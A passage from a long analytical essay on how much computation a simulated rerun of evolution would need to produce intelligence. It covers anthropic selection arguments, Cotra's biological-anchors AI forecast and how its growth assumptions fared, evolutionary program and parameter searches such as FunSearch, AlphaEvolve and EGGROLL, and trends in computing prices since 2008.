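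Self-indication overwhelmingly favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because that would produce many more civilisations. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that intelligence evolves easily or rarely would end up considering the easy case 10^1000 times as likely. Shulman and Bostrom recognised that many people will distrust such a strong conclusion from almost no data. The same rule makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, if the prior probability of this is above zero. Even under self-indication, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, and each order of magnitude would add 6.7 years to the forecast.

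Self-sampling gives no such boost, so anyone who relies on it needs evidence that the selection effect can't explain. Other intelligent animals provide some. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use, as did crows and elephants on other branches. The selection effect explains why observers find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not why it also evolved in other lineages. Its repeated appearance suggests that getting from a simple worm to a clever animal doesn't take extraordinary luck.

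This evidence covers only part of the evolution of human intelligence. All these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, and nervous systems may have evolved only by luck. The ancestor might also have had some obscure feature that made larger brains possible later. Eyes show how this could happen, because the very different eyes of humans, octopuses and flies all use light-sensitive proteins that their common ancestor already had. Octopuses and crows also don't show that it is easy to evolve from their level of intelligence to ours. No other species has done so, although humans might have prevented that by getting there first.

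The timing of evolution provides a second kind of evidence. Suppose intelligence requires several "hard steps" in sequence, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps in a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power n. Among planets where intelligence evolves, the share where it does so within the first fraction f of the habitable period is therefore f^n. Humans appeared about four fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period, with roughly 1.1 billion years left.

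If there were seven hard steps, 0.8^7, or 21 percent, of the planets where intelligence evolved would have produced it as early as Earth did. Shulman and Bostrom took this figure from the economist Robin Hanson. With 20 steps the share falls to about 1 percent, and with 100 it is one in five billion. So evolution can't have depended on hundreds of hard steps, and under the same model it is very unlikely that more than one occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. The late appearance of intelligence on Earth is also evidence against its being very easy to evolve, because in that case it should have appeared much earlier.

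But the model limits the number of hard steps without limiting how hard each one is. Hanson compared the steps to locks that someone must open by trial and error within an hour. Among the attempts that succeed, a lock that takes a million years on average opens in about 15 minutes, just like one that takes ten hours. A single step could therefore account for all of the improbability in the one-in-10^1000 case. This makes the result more useful to engineers designing an AI, who have fewer difficult inventions to replace, than to anyone rerunning evolution, who has to overcome the combined odds.

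In the LessWrong discussion *[LINK] How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, one reader objected that the model ignores mass extinctions, which could undo a hard step. In the published paper, Shulman and Bostrom accept that this would make the model underestimate the number of steps, but argue that the effect is small at plausible rates of catastrophe. The abstract quoted in that discussion, from an earlier draft, said that a probabilistic version of the evolutionary argument survives "largely intact". The published abstract is more cautious, saying that the selection-effect objection can be wholly or moderately defused, depending on disputed questions about self-sampling and self-indication, and that other challenges remain.

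Shulman later became more confident. He told Patel that the selection effect was "not that important an issue", because engineers can skip any steps that required luck in forming cells or brains. For the evolution from other primates to humans, he cited the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, whose neuron counts suggest that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. These are good reasons to expect that intelligence isn't extraordinarily hard to build. But they make a rerun of evolution more likely to succeed only if it starts after the lucky steps, for example from a copy of a real animal's nervous system. The copy would have to include whatever allowed that nervous system to evolve into a human one, which is still unknown.

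## The evolution estimate in Cotra's 2020 AI forecast

Shulman and Bostrom declined to say how much computing engineers could save on a rerun of evolution, so their estimate did not give a date. Eight years later, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy used evolution as one input to a dated forecast. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated the computation needed to train a "transformative" AI model, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra assumed the algorithms of 2020 and used brains and evolution to guide her estimate. She then extended trends in hardware prices, spending and software to estimate when a developer could afford that much computation.

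### What the evolution anchor counts

The evolution anchor is the total computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra dated the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, which she rounded to 10^16 seconds. She assumed that the average animal since then was as simple as a nematode. The nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, so she assigned each animal 10^4 FLOP/s, and she assumed that 10^21 were alive at any time.

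10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s per worm = 10^25 FLOP/s

10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

Today's seven billion humans together perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, almost as much computation as the worms, but there were few or no humans for nearly all of evolution.

Completing this total in one year, as Shulman and Bostrom assumed, would require about a third of the computing speed at the corrected minimum of their range. The two estimates agree more closely than their inputs do. A worm has about 300 neurons, so Cotra in effect counted 3 × 10^23 neurons at 33 FLOP/s each, while the corrected minimum has 10^25 neurons at 1 FLOP/s each. Both come to about 10^25 FLOP/s. The remaining factor of three arises because Cotra used 10^16 seconds of evolution, while the corrected minimum uses a billion years.

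Cotra's estimate therefore assumes little computation per neuron. At the roadmap's 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP/s for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, simulating her worms would take about 4 × 10^45 FLOP in total.

### Matching a brain without emulating it

Whether simulated neurons that take little compute are good enough depends on what the computer has to reproduce. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task as well as a brain does. He compared this with studying an old steel bridge to learn how many bricks would be enough for a new one that has to carry the same traffic but doesn't need the same girders.

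Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and saw a less than 10 percent chance that the task needs more than 10^21. He gave most weight to estimates based on counting the signals that pass through synapses, which suggested 10^13 to 10^17. As a check, he calculated that the brain's 20 watts would allow about 10^22 bit erasures a second at the Landauer limit, which makes a much higher requirement unlikely. He also warned that neuroscientists disagree and that his interviewees may have favoured low figures.

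An emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal dynamics as well as its abilities. The workshop behind the 2008 roadmap favoured levels of detail that require 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, and the detailed model from 2025 requires 1.4 × 10^19. The 2025 figure is about four orders of magnitude higher than Carlsmith's 10^15, a difference of 24 years of hardware progress at the recent rate. The two figures are compatible, but someone who wants a particular person's mind to continue needs the larger one, because Carlsmith left personal identity and consciousness out of his definition of a task.

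By Carlsmith's estimate, the hardware to run a brain-equivalent system was already cheap in 2020. A V100, then a common AI chip, delivered about 10^14 FLOP/s for roughly $10,000, so ten of them had enough nominal speed. Training a system takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that uses 10^10 FLOP to label one picture but took 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. The evolution anchor treats the whole history of animal life as a training run.

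### Its weight in the forecast

Cotra combined six anchors. Epoch AI's summary of her forecast gives these medians and weights:

| Anchor | Training modelled on | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | a brain-sized network learning from tasks of seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | a network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
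| Neural network, medium horizon | tasks of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | tasks of days to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10 percent covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

Cotra gave the evolution anchor little weight because it assumes that human-designed algorithms barely improve on natural selection starting from a few dozen randomly connected cells. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, called the analysis "very conservative" for a similar reason. He argued that even if human brains reason in some unique way, rerunning the whole history of selection should rediscover it. This makes the anchor a useful near upper bound for people who doubt that current AI methods can reach human abilities. It isn't a true upper bound, because evolution may have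 been lucky and a rerun would have to simulate more than neurons.

### Trends with ceilings

Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude, then level off. She also assumed that after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. In her forecast, better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, down to a different minimum for each anchor. For the evolution anchor, she assumed a halving every two years and a minimum of 10^36 FLOP, a reduction of five orders of magnitude. That is the smallest of the three reductions that Shulman and Bostrom mentioned.

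Together these assumptions gave a median date of 2052, with an 8 percent chance that someone could afford the training before 2030 and a 78 percent chance before 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Karnofsky puts the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about 50 percent if evolution is the only anchor. A rough calculation shows why. Cotra based her computing prices on the V100, which rented for about $1 an hour, so a dollar bought at most 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP. After a millionfold fall in price, a dollar would buy 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and 10^36 FLOP would cost $2.8 trillion. That would be 1 percent of American GDP once the economy reached about 13 times its 2020 size, which would happen around 2108 at 3 percent annual growth.

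In this calculation, the limits on software and hardware progress matter more than the growth rates. Software stops improving after 33 years and hardware after 50, so from about 2070 only economic growth brings the project closer. A tenfold change in either limit moves the date by 78 years, the time an economy growing at 3 percent a year takes to grow tenfold.

Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, collected Cotra's caveats about the hardware ceiling. Cotra considered her price forecast most solid until about 2040 and "substantially more murky" after that. She would also have bet that computing per dollar would eventually pass the ceiling, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, through optical computing or some other new kind of hardware.

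### The same search at 2025 prices

At the end-2025 price of about 9 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar, $1 billion could buy AI chips with a combined speed of 9 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Running them for four years at 40 percent of peak speed would yield about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The evolution anchor is 13.4 orders of magnitude larger.

The table shows how long the project would have to wait before buying its chips. Hardware improves by 49 percent a year in every column.

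| Budget | Hardware gains only | With Cotra's software gains for evolution | With software efficiency tripling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 77 years | 48 years | 21 years |
| $1 trillion | 60 years | 32 years | 16 years |

The run adds four years to each figure. The waits of 77, 60 and 48 years all require hardware to improve by more than the six orders of magnitude Cotra allowed, so on her assumptions those projects would never start. The trillion-dollar budget is about 3 percent of current American GDP.

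Raising the budget a thousandfold brings the date forward by 17 years if only hardware improves, while adding a yearly tripling in software efficiency brings it forward by 56 years. Most of the disagreement about the date is therefore over whether that tripling applies.

### Do language-model gains carry over?

The tripling comes from language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists three estimates of how quickly language model software improves. Epoch AI found that the training computation needed for a fixed performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed fourfold. Gundlach and colleagues got about threefold by taking price trends for open models and dividing out the effect of cheaper hardware. The figures are close, but they may not be estimates of the same thing,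 since one is a measurement of training computation, one is an executive's guess and one is calculated from prices. Epoch AI's separate best guess of tenfold a year would cut the 21-year wait to 11.

It is doubtful that any of these rates applies to evolution. Language models are trained by gradient descent, in which the training program calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error. An evolutionary search uses only each candidate's score, so better ways of using gradients would not improve it. Some gains would carry over, such as network designs that need less computation to run, because most of the search's computation goes to running candidates.

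The size of the assumed reduction is another reason for doubt. Tripling efficiency every year for 21 years lowers the requirement from 10^41 to about 10^31 FLOP, which is less than Cotra's median for the short-horizon neural network. A search that efficient would no longer resemble natural selection. Engineers might well find such a method, but the evolution anchor would not help estimate how much compute it needs.

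Cotra's assumption for evolution is more defensible because it limits how far the compute requirement can fall. She reasoned that better algorithms can save less on anchors that already require little compute, so she allowed the largest saving for the evolution anchor, which requires the most compute. But she based the rate of improvement on image classifiers and optimization software, neither of which is evidence about evolutionary search. For a literal rerun of evolution, the hardware-only column is the safest starting point, and any software gain needs separate evidence.

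### Environments, energy and luck

A rerun of evolution would have to simulate the animals' environment as well as their brains. The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised this objection in 2022, comparing the problem with AlphaGo, whose training required a simulated Go board as well as a player. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, used his examples to estimate the extra computation. Running the hardware recommended for the video game Minecraft throughout evolution would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and running a supercomputer's model of the atmosphere would take 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Both are negligible compared with Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP.

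Those figures cover one shared world, with no detail at the scale of a worm. One reply to Sempere instead considered allotting 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s to the environment, which would raise the total by only 40 percent. Divided over the Earth's surface, this provides about 8 × 10^11 FLOP/s for every square ten metres on a side, more than the hardware for a game of Minecraft provides. But each square would contain about 200 million worms, leaving 4,000 FLOP/s to simulate each one's surroundings. Giving every worm 10^11 FLOP/s, the equivalent of a modest graphics chip, would raise the total to 10^48.

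Nobody knows how detailed the simulated environment has to be. Cotra expected it to need less computing than the brains, since game-playing AI systems use about as much computing as the games they play, and larger systems could still learn more from the same games. If the environment needed as much as the brains, the total would double and the wait would grow by less than two years. But the anchor is appealing because evolution actually produced intelligence, and it is a guess that simple games could do the same. Ahuja and Schmidt made this point after trying to find the simplest sufficient environment and giving up. An upper bound based on 10^41 FLOP should therefore allow for several more orders of magnitude.

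Another group of estimates starts from energy instead of counting worms. The researcher Ege Erdil took the 4 × 10^24 joules that the Earth receives from the Sun each year and calculated how many bit erasures that energy could power at the Landauer limit. He then reduced the answer by about 11 orders of magnitude, because a FLOP takes many erasures, real systems are far less efficient than the limit, the Earth is warmer than the 3 kelvin he started from, and most sunlight contributes nothing to evolution. That left 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

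Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer limit with the rate at which a human body or brain turns energy into computation. They got 2 × 10^40 FLOP using the body and 6 × 10^40 using the brain, and proposed the lower figure as a better upper bound than Cotra's. They describe the energy as what the Earth receives from the Sun, but this can't be the whole calculation. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts would turn a billion years of sunlight into 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Getting 6 × 10^40 at that efficiency requires counting less than a millionth of the sunlight, which might happen if the calculation included only the energy animals use. The result is a rough check on Cotra's total, not a firm bound. It also leaves out the environment, which could take more energy to simulate than it used in reality.

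Erdil separately estimated that evolution's luck could add as many as six orders of magnitude. He also gave a reason for adding nothing. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared in the past 10 million years, while the improbable steps in evolution were hundreds of millions of years apart, those abilities probably didn't depend on one.

The table converts each proposal into years of hardware progress at 49 percent a year.

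| Proposal | Total FLOP | Change in the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, at the human body's efficiency | 2 × 10^40 | 4 years shorter |
| One shared world like Minecraft or a weather model | 10^41 | none |
| Energy, at the Landauer limit with reductions | 10^45 | 23 years longer |
| Luck | up to 10^47 | up to 35 years longer |
| A graphics chip for every worm | 10^48 | 40 years longer |
| Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10^60 | 110 years longer |

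The last row comes from a blogger who argued that only a molecular simulation gives a true upper bound. The estimate assumes one FLOP per atom per second, which Ahuja and Schmidt consider far too low, and multiplies the number of atoms in ten billion people by an arbitrary factor of one million to cover everything else.

None of these revisions matters much to Cotra's overall forecast. The evolution anchor has a weight of 10 percent, and about half of that already falls after 2100, so even moving the rest past 2100 would lower the chance of transformative AI by 2100 from 78 percent to about 73 percent.

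### What happened to the growth rates

By 2026 Cotra's median looked much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error using a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the growth rates in Cotra's forecast and a successor model with Epoch AI's data. The comparison uses "effective compute", which is training computation multiplied by the gain in software efficiency.

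| Yearly growth factor | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Software efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Cotra forecast spending and hardware prices fairly accurately, though prices have recently fallen faster than she assumed. She did not account for training runs getting longer. Software accounts for about three quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude.

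Cotra's main evidence on software was a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the computation needed to match the 2012 program AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a halving time of two to three years because she expected broad abilities to improve more slowly than performance on a single benchmark. This adjustment explains only about a third of the error in her software estimate, since even the original rate was a gain of 68 percent a year, compared with a measured 200 percent. Astral Codex Ten attributes the rest to the choice of task, because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for AlexNet's problem, while the most advanced models still had a lot of room to improve. Cotra had written that she spent less time on software than on any other part of the model.

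A simple calculation reproduces the effect on the date. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, which is 11.5 orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon anchor. Growth of 3.6-fold a year closes that gap in 21 years, and growth of 10.7-fold closes it in 11, by 2031. Crox's recalculation of the successor model gives 2030. Cotra's median was more than 21 years away because she expected growth to slow after 2025 and some of her anchors are higher.

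Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 in 2022, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate most AI research would be transformative, a lower bar than automating science in general.

Other forecasters did no better with the same model. In a 2022 tournament, people with strong forecasting records predicted hardware prices, spending and software progress. Hadshar put their median predictions into Cotra's model and got a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60 percent by 2100. By 2023, Epoch AI's data showed that some of the tournament's predictions were wrong, even though they came two years after Cotra's.

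The method held up better than the date, because AI kept improving as effective compute grew. The 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project still expresses its main milestone, an AI that a leading company would value above its human programmers, as a required amount of effective compute. It bases that amount on the length of the coding tasks AI systems can complete, rather than on brains or evolution.

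Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, pointed out that Cotra's model was too confident about the date because it treated the rates of price decline and software progress as single values, a weakness that better inputs alone wouldn't fix. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the current median forecast. Using a range of possible growth rates would have shown how strongly the result depended on software.

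This record provides little evidence about the evolution anchor. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* put the largest training run of 2025 at about 10^25.9 FLOP, below the median of every anchor. Software efficiency gains of threefold a year for five years make that equivalent to about 10^28 FLOP in 2020 terms, enough for the lifetime anchor but almost 13 orders of magnitude short of the evolution anchor. The blogger Nostalgebraist had objected that Cotra's forecast mostly restates the assumption that Moore's law will continue. Astral Codex Ten replies that the assumption hardly mattered, because AI now seems likely to reach human level before Moore's law fails. That reply works for the lower anchors, but rerunning evolution would still depend on decades of further hardware progress.

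## What evolutionary search costs in practice

Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is an estimate of how much computation nature used. An engineer planning a search would start from the number of candidates and the cost of testing each one:

total cost = candidates per generation × number of generations × cost of one fitness test

This leaves out the computation needed to make the candidates, which is usually small. Copying a network and randomly changing its connections takes roughly one operation per connection, while testing it uses every connection at each time step, often for millions of steps.

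### A worked example

If each candidate is a brain-like network that needs 10^15 FLOP/s, and each test simulates 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) of its life, one test takes 10^24 FLOP. A search with a million candidates in each of 10,000 generations runs 10^10 tests, for a total of 10^34 FLOP. If the test lasts only 10^3 seconds (about 17 minutes), it takes 10^18 FLOP, and the whole search needs 10^28 FLOP.

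At end-2025 prices, with chips running for three years at 40 percent of peak speed, the search with short tests would need about $3 billion of chips. The search with lifelong tests would need $3 quadrillion, nearly 30 times the world's annual output. If hardware kept improving at the recent rate, the cost of the search with lifelong tests would take 35 years to fall to $3 billion.

Short tests also save time, because each generation can start only after the previous one has been tested. At the speed of a living brain, 10,000 generations take 116 days with 17-minute tests and 317,000 years with 32-year tests. To finish the longer search in a decade, the computer would have to run every candidate about 32,000 times faster than a living brain, no matter how many candidates it could run at once.

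The number of candidates is the least certain input. Eric Baum very roughly estimated that 10^30 to 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. Cotra's figures fit that range, since 10^41 FLOP would cover about 10^31 worms if each lived for two weeks. Nature could test so many because most tests took little compute, about 10^10 FLOP for a worm's whole life. Giving 10^30 candidates a 32-year test with a human-sized brain would take 10^54 FLOP. The example therefore already assumes a large reduction in compute, because it tries at least 20 orders of magnitude fewer candidates than nature did.

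### What a short test misses

A 17-minute test can't show whether a candidate would learn a language over several years. Selection would favour candidates that perform well immediately, so a slow learner that would eventually become more capable could lose to one with a few built-in skills.

Engineers could reduce this problem by testing in stages. If every candidate in the example takes the short test and the best one in a million also gets a full simulated life, the 10^4 long tests take 10^28 FLOP in total, which only doubles the compute the search needs. But this works only if early performance predicts later ability. If it doesn't, the short test discards the candidates that would have become most capable.

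*Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (Real, Moore and colleagues, 2017) describes an early large experiment that gives some evidence on test length. The experiment evolved the designs of neural networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. Each run kept a population of 1,000 networks on 250 machines. Each machine repeatedly picked two networks at random, deleted the less accurate one and copied the other with a random change, such as an extra layer. It then trained the copy on 25,600 batches of 50 images and scored it on images held back from training.

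A run took 9 × 10^19 FLOP on average, 21 orders of magnitude less than Cotra's total for evolution. The networks reached an average accuracy of 94.1 percent, compared with 96.7 percent for the best human-designed network that Real and colleagues listed. In further experiments with a fixed running time, more training per network gave better final results, despite leaving time for fewer candidates. Part of that gain came from finishing the training, so the result doesn't show that longer tests are a better way to choose designs.

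The search also used a shortcut that animals lack. A copied network kept its parent's trained connections wherever they still fitted, so it began with much of what its parent had learned. Without this inheritance, accuracy fell to 92.2 percent with the same amount of computation.

*TAPAS* (2018) went further and replaced the training with a program that predicts a network's accuracy. Simulating the same kind of search then took 2 × 10^11 FLOP, and training the three best networks took another 3 × 10^15. The total is about 30,000 times less than the original search used. But such a predictor depends on past results from similar networks, and nobody has comparable results for evolving minds.

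### Language models that propose changes

Random changes to a computer program usually break it, so researchers who evolved programs had to design a suitable set of permitted changes for each problem. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used a language model instead. Their system, FunSearch, prompts the model with two of the better programs found so far to generate a new version, which a separate program scores. Because the model was trained on human code, its suggestions are more useful than random edits.

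FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, larger than any set known before. A brute-force search would have to consider about 3^1,600 possibilities, or 10^763, while FunSearch's results took on the order of a million samples from its language model. Only 4 of 140 runs found the set, so a project should expect to need about 35 runs per success, which takes about 1.5 orders of magnitude more compute than a single run.

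According to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, needs only thousands of samples. It uses stronger models than FunSearch, gives them more information about earlier attempts and lets them edit whole files. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. Results got worse when the researchers used only a small model, and when they turned evolution off by giving the model the same starting program every time.

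AlphaEvolve tests fewer candidates than FunSearch, so it can test each one for longer. FunSearch needed tests that took at most 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing on each candidate. At those limits, a million FunSearch tests would take about 330,000 hours and 3,000 AlphaEvolve tests would take 300,000, so the total testing time is similar.

The candidate count can also understate the amount of searching. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems, usually by evolving programs that search for a solution rather than programs that construct one directly. Each search program counts as one candidate, though it might get 100 seconds to examine millions of possibilities.

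*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes one of the larger searches of that year, which used AlphaEvolve to look for game-playing methods. Each run tested about 6,400 programs and used 850 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. At list prices, a run cost about $5,400, or 85 cents per program. If the model used 100 billion parameters for every token, each run took about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly twice as much as a run by Real and colleagues nine years earlier. This estimate excludes the computation used to train the model.

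### The price of a proposal

When a language model writes the candidates, making them is no longer cheap, so the formula needs another term:

total cost = number of candidates × (cost of proposing one + cost of testing it)

When solutions to a mathematical problem can be tested quickly, generating a candidate can cost more than testing it. Georgiev and colleagues found that the cheapest way to beat the published result on one simple problem was to run a small language model many times, for a few dollars in total. The small model needed about twice as many calls as a large one that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token. On a harder problem, the small model never found the most elaborate solutions.

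Comparing search methods by the number of candidates they generate can make evolution look more efficient than it is. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reanalysed 600 runs in which each evolved proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because the prompts included earlier programs. With the same number of tokens, a model that writes each program independently can make roughly six times as many attempts. At equal token counts, evolution's lead was 5 percent or less in 12 of 15 comparisons.

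In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave several methods a budget of 600,000 tokens (about $4) for each of 40 programming-contest problems. Their version of ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system, tested 27 programs per problem and scored 1,402 points on average. A method that wrote each program independently produced 96 candidates and scored 1,426. The best method, which revised one program at a time using its test results and started over every six attempts, tested 54 programs and scored 1,560. On these problems, feedback from tests was more useful than a large archive of past candidates.

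How a budget is divided between candidates and generations also matters. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, compared runs with different numbers of starting points and iterations. On one task, the method that ranked worst with one starting point ranked best with forty. The cost formula gives the same total for two runs that test the same number of candidates at the same cost per candidate, but it can't be used to predict which run will succeed.

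### Evolving a network's parameters

The language-model searches evolve programs. Real and colleagues evolved network designs but trained the connections with gradient descent. A search that set the connections by selection would be a closer parallel to evolving brains. Evolution strategies do this by adding random noise to a network's parameters to make many variants, scoring each one, and moving the parameters towards the variants that scored well.

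*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports using evolution strategies to improve language models with up to eight billion parameters on an arithmetic puzzle. Average accuracy across seven models rose from 8 to 44 percent, while the best reinforcement-learning method reached 29 percent with the same number of test examples. Each generation had only 30 variants, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more for networks a thousand times smaller.

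A population of 30 was probably enough because the models were already trained. Qiu and colleagues suggest that only a few directions of change may matter in such a model. Starting from random parameters is much harder. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 variants per generation and found that large populations were necessary.

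The EGGROLL method makes it practical to test many variants by restricting the noise used to create them to a form that lets a chip share most of the arithmetic among them. This made training about a hundred times faster for models with a billion parameters. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) has since improved the method and tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

The million variants shared a batch of 16 pieces of text. Gradient descent needs the equivalent of about three runs of the network per piece, or 48 per update, while the evolutionary method needs at least one run per variant. Each evolutionary update therefore took at least 20,000 times as many runs as a gradient descent update would on the same batch. The evolved model predicted text slightly better than a comparison model trained by gradient descent, at 3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, but both results are weak, since ordinary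 file compression typically does better on English.

The budgets range from a few dollars to thousands, and the sources report them in different units:

| Search | Source of changes | Candidates | Reported budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and colleagues, 2017 | random choice from a human-written list | 1,000 alive at a time | 9 × 10^19 FLOP per run |
| Romera-Paredes and colleagues, 2023 | language model | about 10^6 | typically 15 model samplers and 150 processors |
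| Novikov and colleagues, 2025 | language models | thousands | up to about 100 hours of computing per test |
| Qiu and colleagues, 2025 | random noise | 30 per generation | same number of test examples as reinforcement learning |
| Sarkar and colleagues, 2025 | random noise | up to 1,048,576 per generation | 16 pieces of text per update |
| *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, 2026 | language model | about 6,400 | 850 million tokens, about $5,400 |
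| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | language model | 27 to 96 per problem | 600,000 tokens, about $4 per problem |

### Which of the hoped-for savings are real?

In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom thought evolutionary search could possibly save 5 to 25 orders of magnitude of computation. The best-supported savings come from better mutations. Language models avoid many useless changes, and AlphaEvolve needed about three orders of magnitude fewer samples than FunSearch. Total computation fell by less, because each proposal and test required more of it.

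This saving can't simply be subtracted from Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, because the searches had help that natural selection did not. The models learned from code that people wrote, and people also supplied the scoring programs and often part of the solution. The searches show that existing knowledge can replace a great deal of trial and error, but they don't show how much trial and error it takes to produce intelligence without that knowledge.

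Tests that need less computation have worked in narrow tasks. The accuracy predictor in *TAPAS* cut the computation needed for a search by 4.5 orders of magnitude, and AlphaEvolve uses easy tests to reject weak programs before running harder tests on the rest. In both cases the final goal is easy to measure. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes does poorly when the score doesn't improve smoothly as solutions get better, and nobody has a smooth, automatic score for general intelligence.

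The evidence that engineers can rescue a stuck search is weaker. Real and colleagues freed trapped populations of 50 and 100 networks by raising the mutation rate or erasing what the networks had learned, but they described both methods as quite costly.

The largest possible reductions in computation remain untested. These searches all select only for their chosen score, so none measures how much computation is avoided by selecting for intelligence alone, rather than also for immune systems or fast breeding, as nature did. They also don't show that short tests in a simple artificial world can produce a general mind. A more direct experiment would start with random networks and measure how the required computation grows as the target behaviour advances from a worm's to an insect's.

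## What computing has cost since 2008 and what sets its price

All the forecast dates in the previous sections depend on how quickly computing gets cheaper. The roadmap's two price formulas from 2008 are now old enough to compare with actual prices, and recent data on AI chips show what the money is spent on.

### The commodity formula in 2025

The formula for ordinary computers in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap gives 1.6 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar for 2025, measured in 2007 dollars. Epoch AI puts the 2025 price of an H100 at $26,000, and NVIDIA lists the chip's speed as 67 × 10^12 FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, which comes to 2.6 × 10^9 FLOP/s per 2025 dollar. American consumer prices rose about 55 percent between 2007 and 2025, so the H100 delivers 4.0 × 10^9 FLOP/s per 2007 dollar, or 2.5 times the forecast.

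Consumer prices are a sensible way to correct for inflation here, although they don't track the price of chips. Our World in Data uses them for its own series because they reflect what else the money could have bought.

The result depends heavily on the precision of the numbers:

| H100 precision | FLOP/s per 2007 dollar | Multiple of the commodity forecast | Share of the supercomputer forecast |
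|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2.0 × 10^9 | 1.3 | 0.5% |
| 32-bit | 4.0 × 10^9 | 2.5 | 1% |
| 16-bit, matrix circuits | 5.9 × 10^10 | 38 | 15% |
| 8-bit, matrix circuits | 1.2 × 10^11 | 75 | 29% |

NVIDIA's specification sheet lists 16-bit and 8-bit speeds twice as high as those used here because its figures are for matrices in which half the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. University of Tübingen's *H100* notes that the speeds are half as high without this skipping.

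The 64-bit row is the closest match to the roadmap's data, because Linpack uses 64-bit numbers. A working computer also needs ordinary processors and a network. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated a hardware cost of $7 billion for xAI's Colossus cluster, which had by then expanded to 200,000 chips. That is $35,000 per chip. At that price, 64-bit arithmetic comes to 1.5 × 10^9 FLOP/s per 2007 dollar, almost exactly the forecast. If the program can use the chip's matrix circuits, the figure is 3.0 × 10^9, which is less than two years ahead of the forecast.

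That is a good result for an 18-year forecast, but the roadmap's uncertainty allowed for a much larger error. Its limits of 3.5 and 8.7 years for the decade time give a range of 1.5 × 10^8 to 7.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar in 2025, which includes every row except the last.

At 16-bit precision, the hardware is about ten years ahead of the commodity trend. An emulation benefits only if its neuron models work with 16-bit numbers and its calculations suit the matrix circuits, and the 2026 memo on emulation argued that they mostly don't.

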